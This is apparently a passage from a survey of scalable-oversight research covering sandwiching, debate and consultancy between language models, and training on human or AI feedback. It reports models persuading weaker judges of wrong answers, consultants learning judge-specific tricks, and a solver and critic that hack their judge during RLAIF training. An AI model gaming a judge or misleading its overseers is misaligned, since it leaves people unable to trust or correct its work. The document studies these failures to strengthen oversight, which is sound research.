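Another reader thought that question answering missed the interesting part of sandwiching, which is conveying a person's goal to the model. A multiple-choice question already contains the goal. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a task where conveying the goal is the main difficulty. A non-expert describes a piece of software in ordinary language, the model writes a requirements document, and success depends on how well the document matches what the user had in mind.

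### Judging programs by what they do

People can sometimes check a program they can't read by looking at its output. Zhong, Snell and colleagues at Berkeley, with a co-author at Microsoft, built a method on this idea in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022). They used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

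For each question, Codex generates up to 16 programs that behave differently. The software creates a tiny database, runs the programs on it and shows a person the question, the database and the outputs. The person only has to choose the right output.

To answer one question, a program must list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but faulty program makes one list of cat owners' first names and another of dog owners', then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake. But if the database contains just two students, Alice Jones with a dog and Alice Smith with a cat, the program returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

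People make mistakes, so a single answer lowers a program's probability without eliminating it:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) \propto p_{\text{old}}(s)\; p(r \mid s(i))$$

Here $s$ is a program, $i$ the invented database, $s(i)$ the program's output and $r$ the person's choice. The last factor is the chance that a person would choose $r$ if $s(i)$ were correct. Zhong and colleagues first assumed that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, and later estimated an error rate for each person. Suppose Codex gives program A a 60% chance of being correct and program B 40%, and the person has three options, including "none of the above". Under the 70% assumption, if the person chooses B's output once, B's chance rises to 84%.

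The software looks for databases of no more than 30 records that will narrow down the candidates most. The databases people saw had eight records on average. Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL watched a 12-minute video and then worked on 240 questions. Two or three students saw each question.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | With students | Original expert labels |
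|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% |

Two of the researchers used the same software to review the questions and corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels, with the agreement of the question set's corresponding author. The experts had worked without suggestions from Codex, and their team had favoured short programs that models could learn easily. The tie with the experts therefore slightly overstates the students' performance, but the students' 16-point improvement over Codex does not depend on the experts' score.

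The method can't find a correct program unless Codex proposed one, which it did for only 88% of the questions. It also tests only what a program returns, so a program whose errors appear in cases too complicated for a 30-record database would pass. Within those limits, this is closer to oversight than the Anthropic chats were, because the students corrected the model on work they could not have done themselves, without having to trust its output.

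### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when people rely on a model's output. They hired 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false, 20 claims each. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, with the aim of fooling readers. Sixteen workers saw only the claims. Each of the others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing each side.

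ChatGPT's explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The Wikipedia paragraphs did about as well, at 73%, but workers needed two and a half minutes per claim to use them and only one minute for the explanation. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, though, so workers would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Splitting the results by whether ChatGPT was right shows why its help was risky:

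| Workers saw the claim and | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Workers who caught an error most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it.

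Showing workers ChatGPT's explanations both for and against a claim removed most of the harm, but also much of the benefit. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting explanation repeated the ranking as fact, the opposing one said he ranked fifth, and workers had no way to look it up. This resembles the single-turn debates at NYU, which didn't help judges either. Sometimes ChatGPT refused to argue for the wrong side, so the two explanations agreed and revealed the answer.

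With 16 workers per condition, differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from 87% to 35% is far too large to be chance. Workers could not question ChatGPT or ask it for a quotation, as the Anthropic participants could, which left open whether a conversation would have prevented the drop.

### Later experiments with people

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 online participants. Each answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers recommended the questioning methods that had seemed to work at Anthropic. They also chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. (The paper calls the model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-3.5 in others.)

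Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, significantly better than participants did with its help. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both, so questioning corrected about one in five of the model's errors.

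Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy (73% versus 69%) was not significantly higher. In a second experiment, people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident even in the incorrect ones.

The ten-point lead over the model had disappeared, but a stronger model is only one possible reason. These participants started barely above chance, so they had little knowledge to add. They also practised on four questions, while the Anthropic participants practised on a hundred and saw the answers. No experiment has yet kept the people and the task the same while making the model stronger.

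In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a way for people to improve the results of a model more accurate than they were. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker with a search engine got 87.7% right, and the average online worker got 75.1%. The checker rated every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used people's answers only for the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of its ratings agreed. On those, a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the workers' majority answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

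Jain and colleagues then gave workers various kinds of help from the checker. On the uncertain sentences, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When workers also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the checker was right and worse if it was wrong, much as Si's workers had. When several workers saw the evidence and voted on each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

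Practice may explain part of that last gain, because the workers who saw the evidence took part later than those who had no help. In an even later round, the evidence made no significant difference, and workers who saw the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who had no help.

The arrangement also depends on the checker being unsure when it is wrong. Based on its accuracy figures, the checker made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on the 280 sentences it was uncertain about. The other 125 were on sentences it had rated with more confidence, where its answer was final.

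## Debates between language models

Since 2019, researchers at NYU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have had language models argue against each other before a judge who knows less than the models do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had designed debate for AI systems, and NYU's students were only stand-ins for those systems. When Google DeepMind's fact-checking model was confidently wrong, its answer stood because nobody contradicted it. A second model could point out such errors.

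Debates between language models clearly help the judge when the debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot see. The benefit is smaller, and sometimes absent, when the judge sees everything and lacks only skill. Some large gains also shrink when researchers compare debate with a stronger baseline.

### Choosing sentences to persuade a reader

In 2019 language models could not yet write a serious argument, so the debaters in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti et al.) picked sentences from a passage instead. The team, at NYU and Facebook AI Research, took questions from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. They trained a judge model to answer the questions and assigned each possible answer an agent that looked for the sentence most likely to make the judge choose that answer. Some agents tried every sentence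 on the judge, while others learned to predict its response.

The sentences also convinced people. After reading one sentence from the best agent on RACE, Mechanical Turk workers picked that agent's answer 42.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Sentences chosen by human annotators did no better (41.6%). The best agent predicted how the judge would respond to each sentence. When another agent tried every sentence on the same judge, workers picked its answer only 38.4% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes found a sentence that triggered a quirk in the judge but meant nothing to a person. Later researchers call this judge hacking.

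The best agent persuaded people 74.6% of the time when its answer was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. Most of this gap reflects what people would have chosen anyway. People who saw no sentence from the agent chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong one 15.8%, so the sentence added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

In another test, all the agents competed to pick sentences, and people read only those sentences, about a fifth of the passage. On RACE, people answered up to 73.2% of questions correctly this way, compared with 82.3% after reading the whole passage. But they answered 69.7% correctly when a simple program, without any competition, picked the sentences closest in wording to the question.

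More persuasive agents could also mislead people. On DREAM, an agent that searched for sentences to convince a larger judge model persuaded people slightly more often than one that used a smaller judge (52.3% versus 50.5%). But people who relied on the more persuasive agents' sentences were less accurate (75.0% versus 83.8%), because those agents were better at supporting wrong answers.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

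Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with models that could write their own arguments. The team came from University College London, Anthropic and four other organisations, and included Perez and Bowman. They borrowed most of NYU's setup: hard QuALITY questions with two answers, a judge who never sees the story, quotations that software checks against the text, and consultancy as the comparison.

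In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. It wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge. This process, called best-of-16 sampling, does not require an answer key.

| Judge saw | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
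| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | 89% (QuALITY's readers) |

The team selected the 21 human judges from 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining themselves well, so this selection didn't use right answers either. The judges did ten points better with debate than with consultancy, the same margin as in NYU's debates between people. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those.

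These results also help explain why the 2023 debates at NYU succeeded where the 2022 ones failed. Of the three reasons that Michael and colleagues had suggested, Khan and colleagues' results leave only one, that the story was hidden from the judges. Their debates had a fixed length, and judges who only read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could ask questions.

The researchers then looked for the trend that Michael and colleagues had inferred from just two levels of skill. They built 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. A tournament gave each debater a rating, as in chess. Judges were more accurate when they heard debates between highly rated debaters. As debaters became more skilled, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while consultants improved more at defending wrong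 answers, and their judges became less accurate.

The choice of underlying model affected the ratings most, so persuasiveness mostly rose with general ability. Drafting more arguments with the same model also increased persuasiveness, so differences between models do not explain all of the variation. All the models had been trained with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues did not know whether the result would hold for a model trying to deceive its judge.

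### Quotations or arguments?

The human debates left open whether judges benefit from the arguments or just from the quotations picked by both sides. Khan and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4-Turbo judge by letting debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. A debater defending a wrong answer can invent a story in its arguments but not in verified quotations. Arguments had also lowered accuracy slightly in NYU's single-turn study. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find that format more natural.

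Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reached a similar conclusion at NYU using stronger comparisons in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same kind of questions about a hidden story and had Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, make the arguments.

| Format | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, which is right half the time | 68% |
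| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two judgements averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having read the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. The advantage shrinks to two points when the judge can read both cases together, and even those two may come from differences in how the researchers trained debaters and consultants. Debates were just as accurate without a second turn, when neither side could reply. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to make debate work, but it hardly mattered here, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at it.

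Results from single consultancy also depend on how readily the judge agrees with the consultant. A judge who sides with every consultant is right only 50% of the time. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan's experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy with that judge therefore partly reflects its tendency to agree. To correct for this, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts by the human judges in the two earlier studies.

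### Training a model to win

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by choosing among drafts. If labs ever use debate for supervision, though, they will train models to win, which puts far more pressure on the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues did this by having their model debate itself:

1. The model first learns to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.
2. It then debates a copy of itself. At each turn, one side writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
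3. The judge reads the finished debates, and each speech's reward is the average confidence that the judge ends up with in that side's answer.
4. Training makes the more highly rewarded speech more likely.

If the two speeches earn rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's target preference for speech 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This equation has the same form as the one OpenAI and DeepMind used in 2017 to link scores to human choices. The constant $\gamma$, which was 7 for debaters, sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the target preference. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the first gets a target preference of about 80%.

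With training, the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points ($p < 10^{-6}$). The training reward never depended on which answer was correct. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but their judge did not become more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Consultants quoted 70% less, though that figure is very noisy, and almost all the quotes in their second speech repeated ones from their first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less on the consultants (0.51). This suggests that consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on their own judge, like the 2019 agents that tried every sentence. Such tricks help debaters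 less, because an opponent with better evidence makes an unsupported claim look weak.

### When nothing is hidden

Reading a few quotations cannot make up for a supervisor's lack of skill. In 2024, the NYU Alignment Research Group tried to reproduce this problem with judges who could not program. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the program would produce. Either two models debated the answer or, in consultancy, a single model argued for one. Judges could also search the web.

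The group ran two pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan's experiment. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4-Turbo on fairly easy programs. One program counted sentences beginning with the word "I", so its output for "Hello world" was zero. A consultant who had to defend the answer "1" claimed that the program followed an abstract, metaphorical logic, but the judge did not believe it. For the second pilot, the researchers switched to Claude 3 Opus and harder programs. Claude refused to cooperate if the instructions hinted at lying, so they removed those hints. They gave the dishonest model a doctored record of each step in the program's run, but this helped only a little, and one consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5.

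The models argued unconvincingly for wrong answers to easy questions and made mistakes on both sides of hard ones. Because judges did well even in consultancy, the experiment did not reproduce the danger it was meant to study, a model that can fool people who know less. The group abandoned the project in this form and wrote a postmortem explaining why the failure was not evidence against debate and asking for ideas on how to make models deceive more convincingly. They thought an AI company might succeed, since it could use a model without the usual honesty training. One reader was puzzled that the judges had hardly used the search engine, when they could have asked both models what to look up.

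In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared, on a much larger scale, debates in which the judge lacked information with debates in which the judge lacked skill. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, one of which combined text with images, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debater, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

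Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But Kenton and colleagues also compared it with a judge who simply answered the question alone. When the debaters had a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, though all did best when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
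|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better ($p = 0.037$) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference ($p = 0.1$) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two middle rows are closest to the situation debate is meant for, because the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Even there, the benefit was small or uncertain. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training had prepared the judges to answer questions but not to evaluate debates.

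They also checked whether better debaters led to better verdicts. Verdicts did improve with better debaters on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, but the relationship was weak on other tasks. Choosing the best of four drafts made arguments more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate. Khan's encouraging trend may therefore depend on the debaters having a text to quote.

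### Letting the model choose its answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers told each model which answer to defend. In practice, a model would normally defend the answer it thought was right. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues therefore picked out the sessions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, was defending the answer it would have chosen itself.

On questions with no hidden information, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 84% while providing no supervision. Judges who heard only a consultant came fairly close to always agreeing, and were right far more often when the consultant was right than when it was wrong. With debate, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong choices but also some of its right ones, so their overall accuracy was no better. A lab might still prefer debate for training, since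 rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

In May 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research and Goyal, an independent researcher, built an experiment around this kind of reward. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for it. In debate, a critic decides whether to agree. The judge, which can see the whole problem, then labels the solution right or wrong. The experiment mainly compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution, so no model has to lie.

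The researchers measured success with macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong solutions and one for right solutions. The score for wrong solutions combines the share of them that the judge catches with the share of the judge's "wrong" labels that are correct. The score for right solutions is calculated the same way. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are right.

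| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
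| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and judges checked much less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited, since the first two pairs in the table have almost the same gap and debate helped only one of them. Prompt wording also matters, since the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

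Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later replies made no measurable difference. Arnesen and colleagues had found the same in debates about hidden stories. When researchers use debate only to reach a verdict, without training the debaters, a single independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit.

### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported using such critiques in training at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

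The same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. After reading a solution and its critique, the judge voted eight times. If a share $r$ of the votes accepted the solution, the solver earned $r$ and the critic $1-r$. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In another condition, an answer key determined the solver's reward, and the results show roughly how well the model could have done with perfect supervision.

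Without a critic, the model soon learned to please the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, the same failure as in OpenAI's summarisation work. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% versus 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues express this as the share of the possible improvement that debate recovered:

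$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The more important result is that accuracy lasted, because in real use there would be no answer key to show when to stop training. Slower training may partly explain why it lasted, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. However, slower training alone would not obviously raise peak accuracy.

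The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a set length, at most 150 words, though they admitted that a short critique might not be able to explain a subtle error. They thought that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking by default. By their account, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 made solvers more accurate but also produced critics that won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues blame the easier problems in that experiment, which left the model little to learn, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

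### When debaters may change their minds

Debate requires the two sides to keep disagreeing even when one has recognized its mistake. Jiang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago, Microsoft, Duke University and George Washington University removed this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026. Their method starts with two models that have given different answers. In each round, the models look for the claim that causes their disagreement, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the conversation and decides. On GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates.

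Their theory shows where this advantage comes from. Suppose one of the two answers is right, the judge accepts any answer on which the models agree, and $q$ is the chance that the judge picks correctly if they still disagree. Ignoring small errors, the judge's accuracy is

$$P(\text{both right}) + q \times P(\text{still disagree})$$

In a debate the models always still disagree, so accuracy is just $q$. If the judge can only guess between the two answers, $q$ is one half, and the accuracy of the collaborative method becomes

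$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[P(\text{both right}) - P(\text{both wrong})]$$

It therefore works better than debate whenever the models persuade each other of the right answer more often than the wrong one. Capable models that are trying to be right should usually do this, but in that case the models correct each other and the judge mostly approves the result.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and argue that a dishonest model would do about as much harm in debate as in their cooperative method. That seems to understate the risk in their method. A debater gains nothing by giving in to a dishonest opponent, but a cooperative model may be persuaded, and the judge then hears no objection. Their result is better evidence for combining the knowledge of honest models than for supervising models that might deceive.

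### Human and model judges

Most of these experiments used models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, but they judge differently. In Khan's experiment, people judging debates were 12 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. People also tended to be underconfident, whereas the model was overconfident, was biased toward longer arguments and sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Having model judges reason step by step did not reliably help, and in the 2024 DeepMind experiments it often made them less accurate, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the stronger debaters'.

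In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The team came from the University of Genoa, the University of Buenos Aires and other institutions in Europe and Argentina. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 with models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. No text was hidden, so the human judges lacked only expertise.

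The researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A judge who believed this would probably also think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research into such aircraft, when it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between two claims of this kind, read one debate about them and chose again.

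| Human judges | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct false beliefs. This is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The judges in the debate group began ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Scores will also rise towards 50% if people merely come to doubt a false belief and start guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the difference between the groups' final scores is not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.25$),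 and the debate group's final score is not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support that.

Among the model judges without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% ($p = 0.044$) and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% ($p = 0.068$). These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had far fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models, because the two groups of judges began with very different knowledge.

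None of the methods for combining several models' judgements made them significantly more accurate, even with more judges. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even if the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed when the group contained different models.

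## Training models on human feedback at universities

RLHF trains a model to produce whatever people approve of, whereas in most debate experiments the judge's verdict had no effect on the models that had argued. Collecting human judgements is expensive, and OpenAI's summarisation team had used tens of thousands of comparisons. University groups had far less money, so some looked for ways to learn more from each judgement, and a Stanford project replaced paid raters with models. In 2024, a team that included researchers from NYU and Berkeley reported that RLHF had made models' mistakes harder for people to spot. Other researchers later found serious problems in that team's training code.

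### Criticism instead of comparisons

A comparison tells a model which of two outputs a person prefers, but not why. At NYU, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used written criticism instead. They again worked with Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model already trained on human feedback, drafts a summary.
2. A person writes what is wrong with it.
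3. InstructGPT reads the post, the draft and the criticism, and writes 20 revisions.
4. A program selects the revision closest in meaning to the criticism, because criticism often describes what a better summary would contain.
5. GPT-3 learns to imitate the selected revisions. This last step is called fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on 100 revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the posters' own 51% of the time, up from 19% without fine-tuning. Most of this gain did not come from the criticism, since GPT-3 reached 44% when fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised drafts. In a direct comparison on 100 posts, the version trained on revisions beat the version trained on drafts 57% of the time, with a standard error of five points, so the difference could easily be chance.

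The revisions are better evidence that criticism helped. Evaluators preferred them to the drafts 67% of the time, and 72% of the revisions incorporated at least one point from the criticism. When InstructGPT revised without seeing the criticism, only 15% did.

The method also needed a very large model. In a preliminary test, models had to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next largest version did so 8.7% of the time. The team used these models over the internet with credits that OpenAI donated.

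### Criticism of code

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied the method to short Python problems, using a 6.1-billion-parameter model they could run themselves. They replaced the similarity score with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs.

In one problem, a program had to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers without checking that they were positive. The critic pointed out that it should ignore negative numbers and zero, and the fix took one extra line.

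The model had failed in all 30 attempts at 321 of the 974 problems. Workers hired through Surge AI chose one failed program for each of these problems, then criticised and repaired it. After quality checks, 195 examples remained, which on average cost $23 and took 27 minutes each. A copy of the model learned from 44 of them to turn criticism into repairs. It then attempted repairs for another 128 problems and produced at least one working program for 78. The original model learned from those 78 programs.

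The mathematics explains why the repairs are useful. The ideal model would write each program $x$ with a probability that grows with its reward $R(x)$:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto e^{\beta R(x)}$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, so a working program is $e^\beta$ times as likely as a failing one. The model cannot learn this from its own attempts on these problems, because every attempt failed, so the working examples come from criticism and repair.

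| What the model learned from | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26% | 59% |
| The question set's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Model repairs based on human criticism | 36% | 68% |
| Criticism and repairs by InstructGPT (better of two versions) | 25% | 59% |

The test had 100 problems, so the three-point lead over human repairs means little, but the gain over no extra training is more convincing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the question set's own solutions helped less because they were written in an unfamiliar style, while the repairs stayed close to what the model already wrote.

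Chen and colleagues put the total at 122 pieces of criticism, but this counts only criticism that led to a working repair in the second stage. People had to criticise 172 programs, which would still cost only about $4,000 at the average rate. They say the larger follow-up on summaries, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), also beat every method that only imitated examples.

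The paper calls this a weak version of scalable oversight, because in principle people only have to evaluate the model's work, not do it themselves. Here, though, the workers could write correct programs, the problems suited beginners, and unit tests determined which repairs were kept. The experiment shows that criticism is an efficient way to teach a model something people already know, but it does not test whether people can criticise work they could not do themselves.

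InstructGPT was a poor critic in 2023, but this finding is probably out of date. In a sample of 50 of its comments, 14% identified nothing to fix in a program that had failed its tests, and some consisted only of praise such as "Great job!" Human critics addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow, and the useful critiques in Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment suggest that it has.

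### Marking good and bad text from the start

Developers normally apply human feedback at the end of training. Before that, in pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of internet text, including insults and people's private details. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether using feedback from the start would be better than making the model unlearn unwanted behaviour later. The team came from the University of Sussex, NYU and three other organisations.

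They compared several methods, and the most successful was also one of the simplest. An automatic scorer rates every sentence in the training text, or every line if the text is code. The researchers insert a marker meaning "good" before each segment that scores above a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. For a document with segments $x_1, \dots, x_n$, ordinary pretraining maximises

$$\log \pi(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

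while the new method, called conditional training, maximises

$$\log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots, c_n, x_n)$$

where each $c_i$ is the marker for segment $x_i$. When somebody uses the finished model, the software starts its text with the "good" marker. The model has still learned from the bad text, but it has also learned that such text follows the other marker.

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and used a classifier to estimate how likely each sample was to be toxic. The average estimate fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Deleting low-scoring documents also worked well, but it made models less capable on two of the three tasks. Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on language understanding tests but did worse on a programming test.

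Models also did better when the markers appeared earlier in training. On the task of avoiding personal information, models trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when the markers appeared only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. However, none of these models used reinforcement learning. The researchers tried it for the late-feedback comparison but left it out because its results were not competitive, so the experiment does not show that early feedback beats well-tuned RLHF.

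The "human preferences" in the title came from the toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a Python style checker, and nobody rated any text for the study. The same tools also scored the finished models, so a model could score well on bad text that the tools failed to detect. The improvement was also incomplete. When InstructGPT searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

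The models had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. The advantage might persist in larger models because they are more resistant to forgetting what they learned in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity after adding such markers to only a fraction of the pretraining text. But that doesn't show how much markers in pretraining would add to the far more extensive later training that leading models now receive.

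### Simulated raters

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a Stanford project partly funded by Open Philanthropy, reduced the cost of feedback by using large language models instead of hired raters to compare pairs of answers, for about a fiftieth of the price. Researchers could develop a training method with these simulated raters and pay people only for a final check. When the team also trained models on real human comparisons, the methods ranked in nearly the same order of performance as they had with simulated raters.

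The simulated raters had to make mistakes. Real raters disagree with one another, and OpenAI's summarisation team had found that a model trained too hard against their choices eventually gets worse. The Stanford team reproduced this decline in simulation only after varying the simulated raters' instructions and randomly reversing some of their choices.

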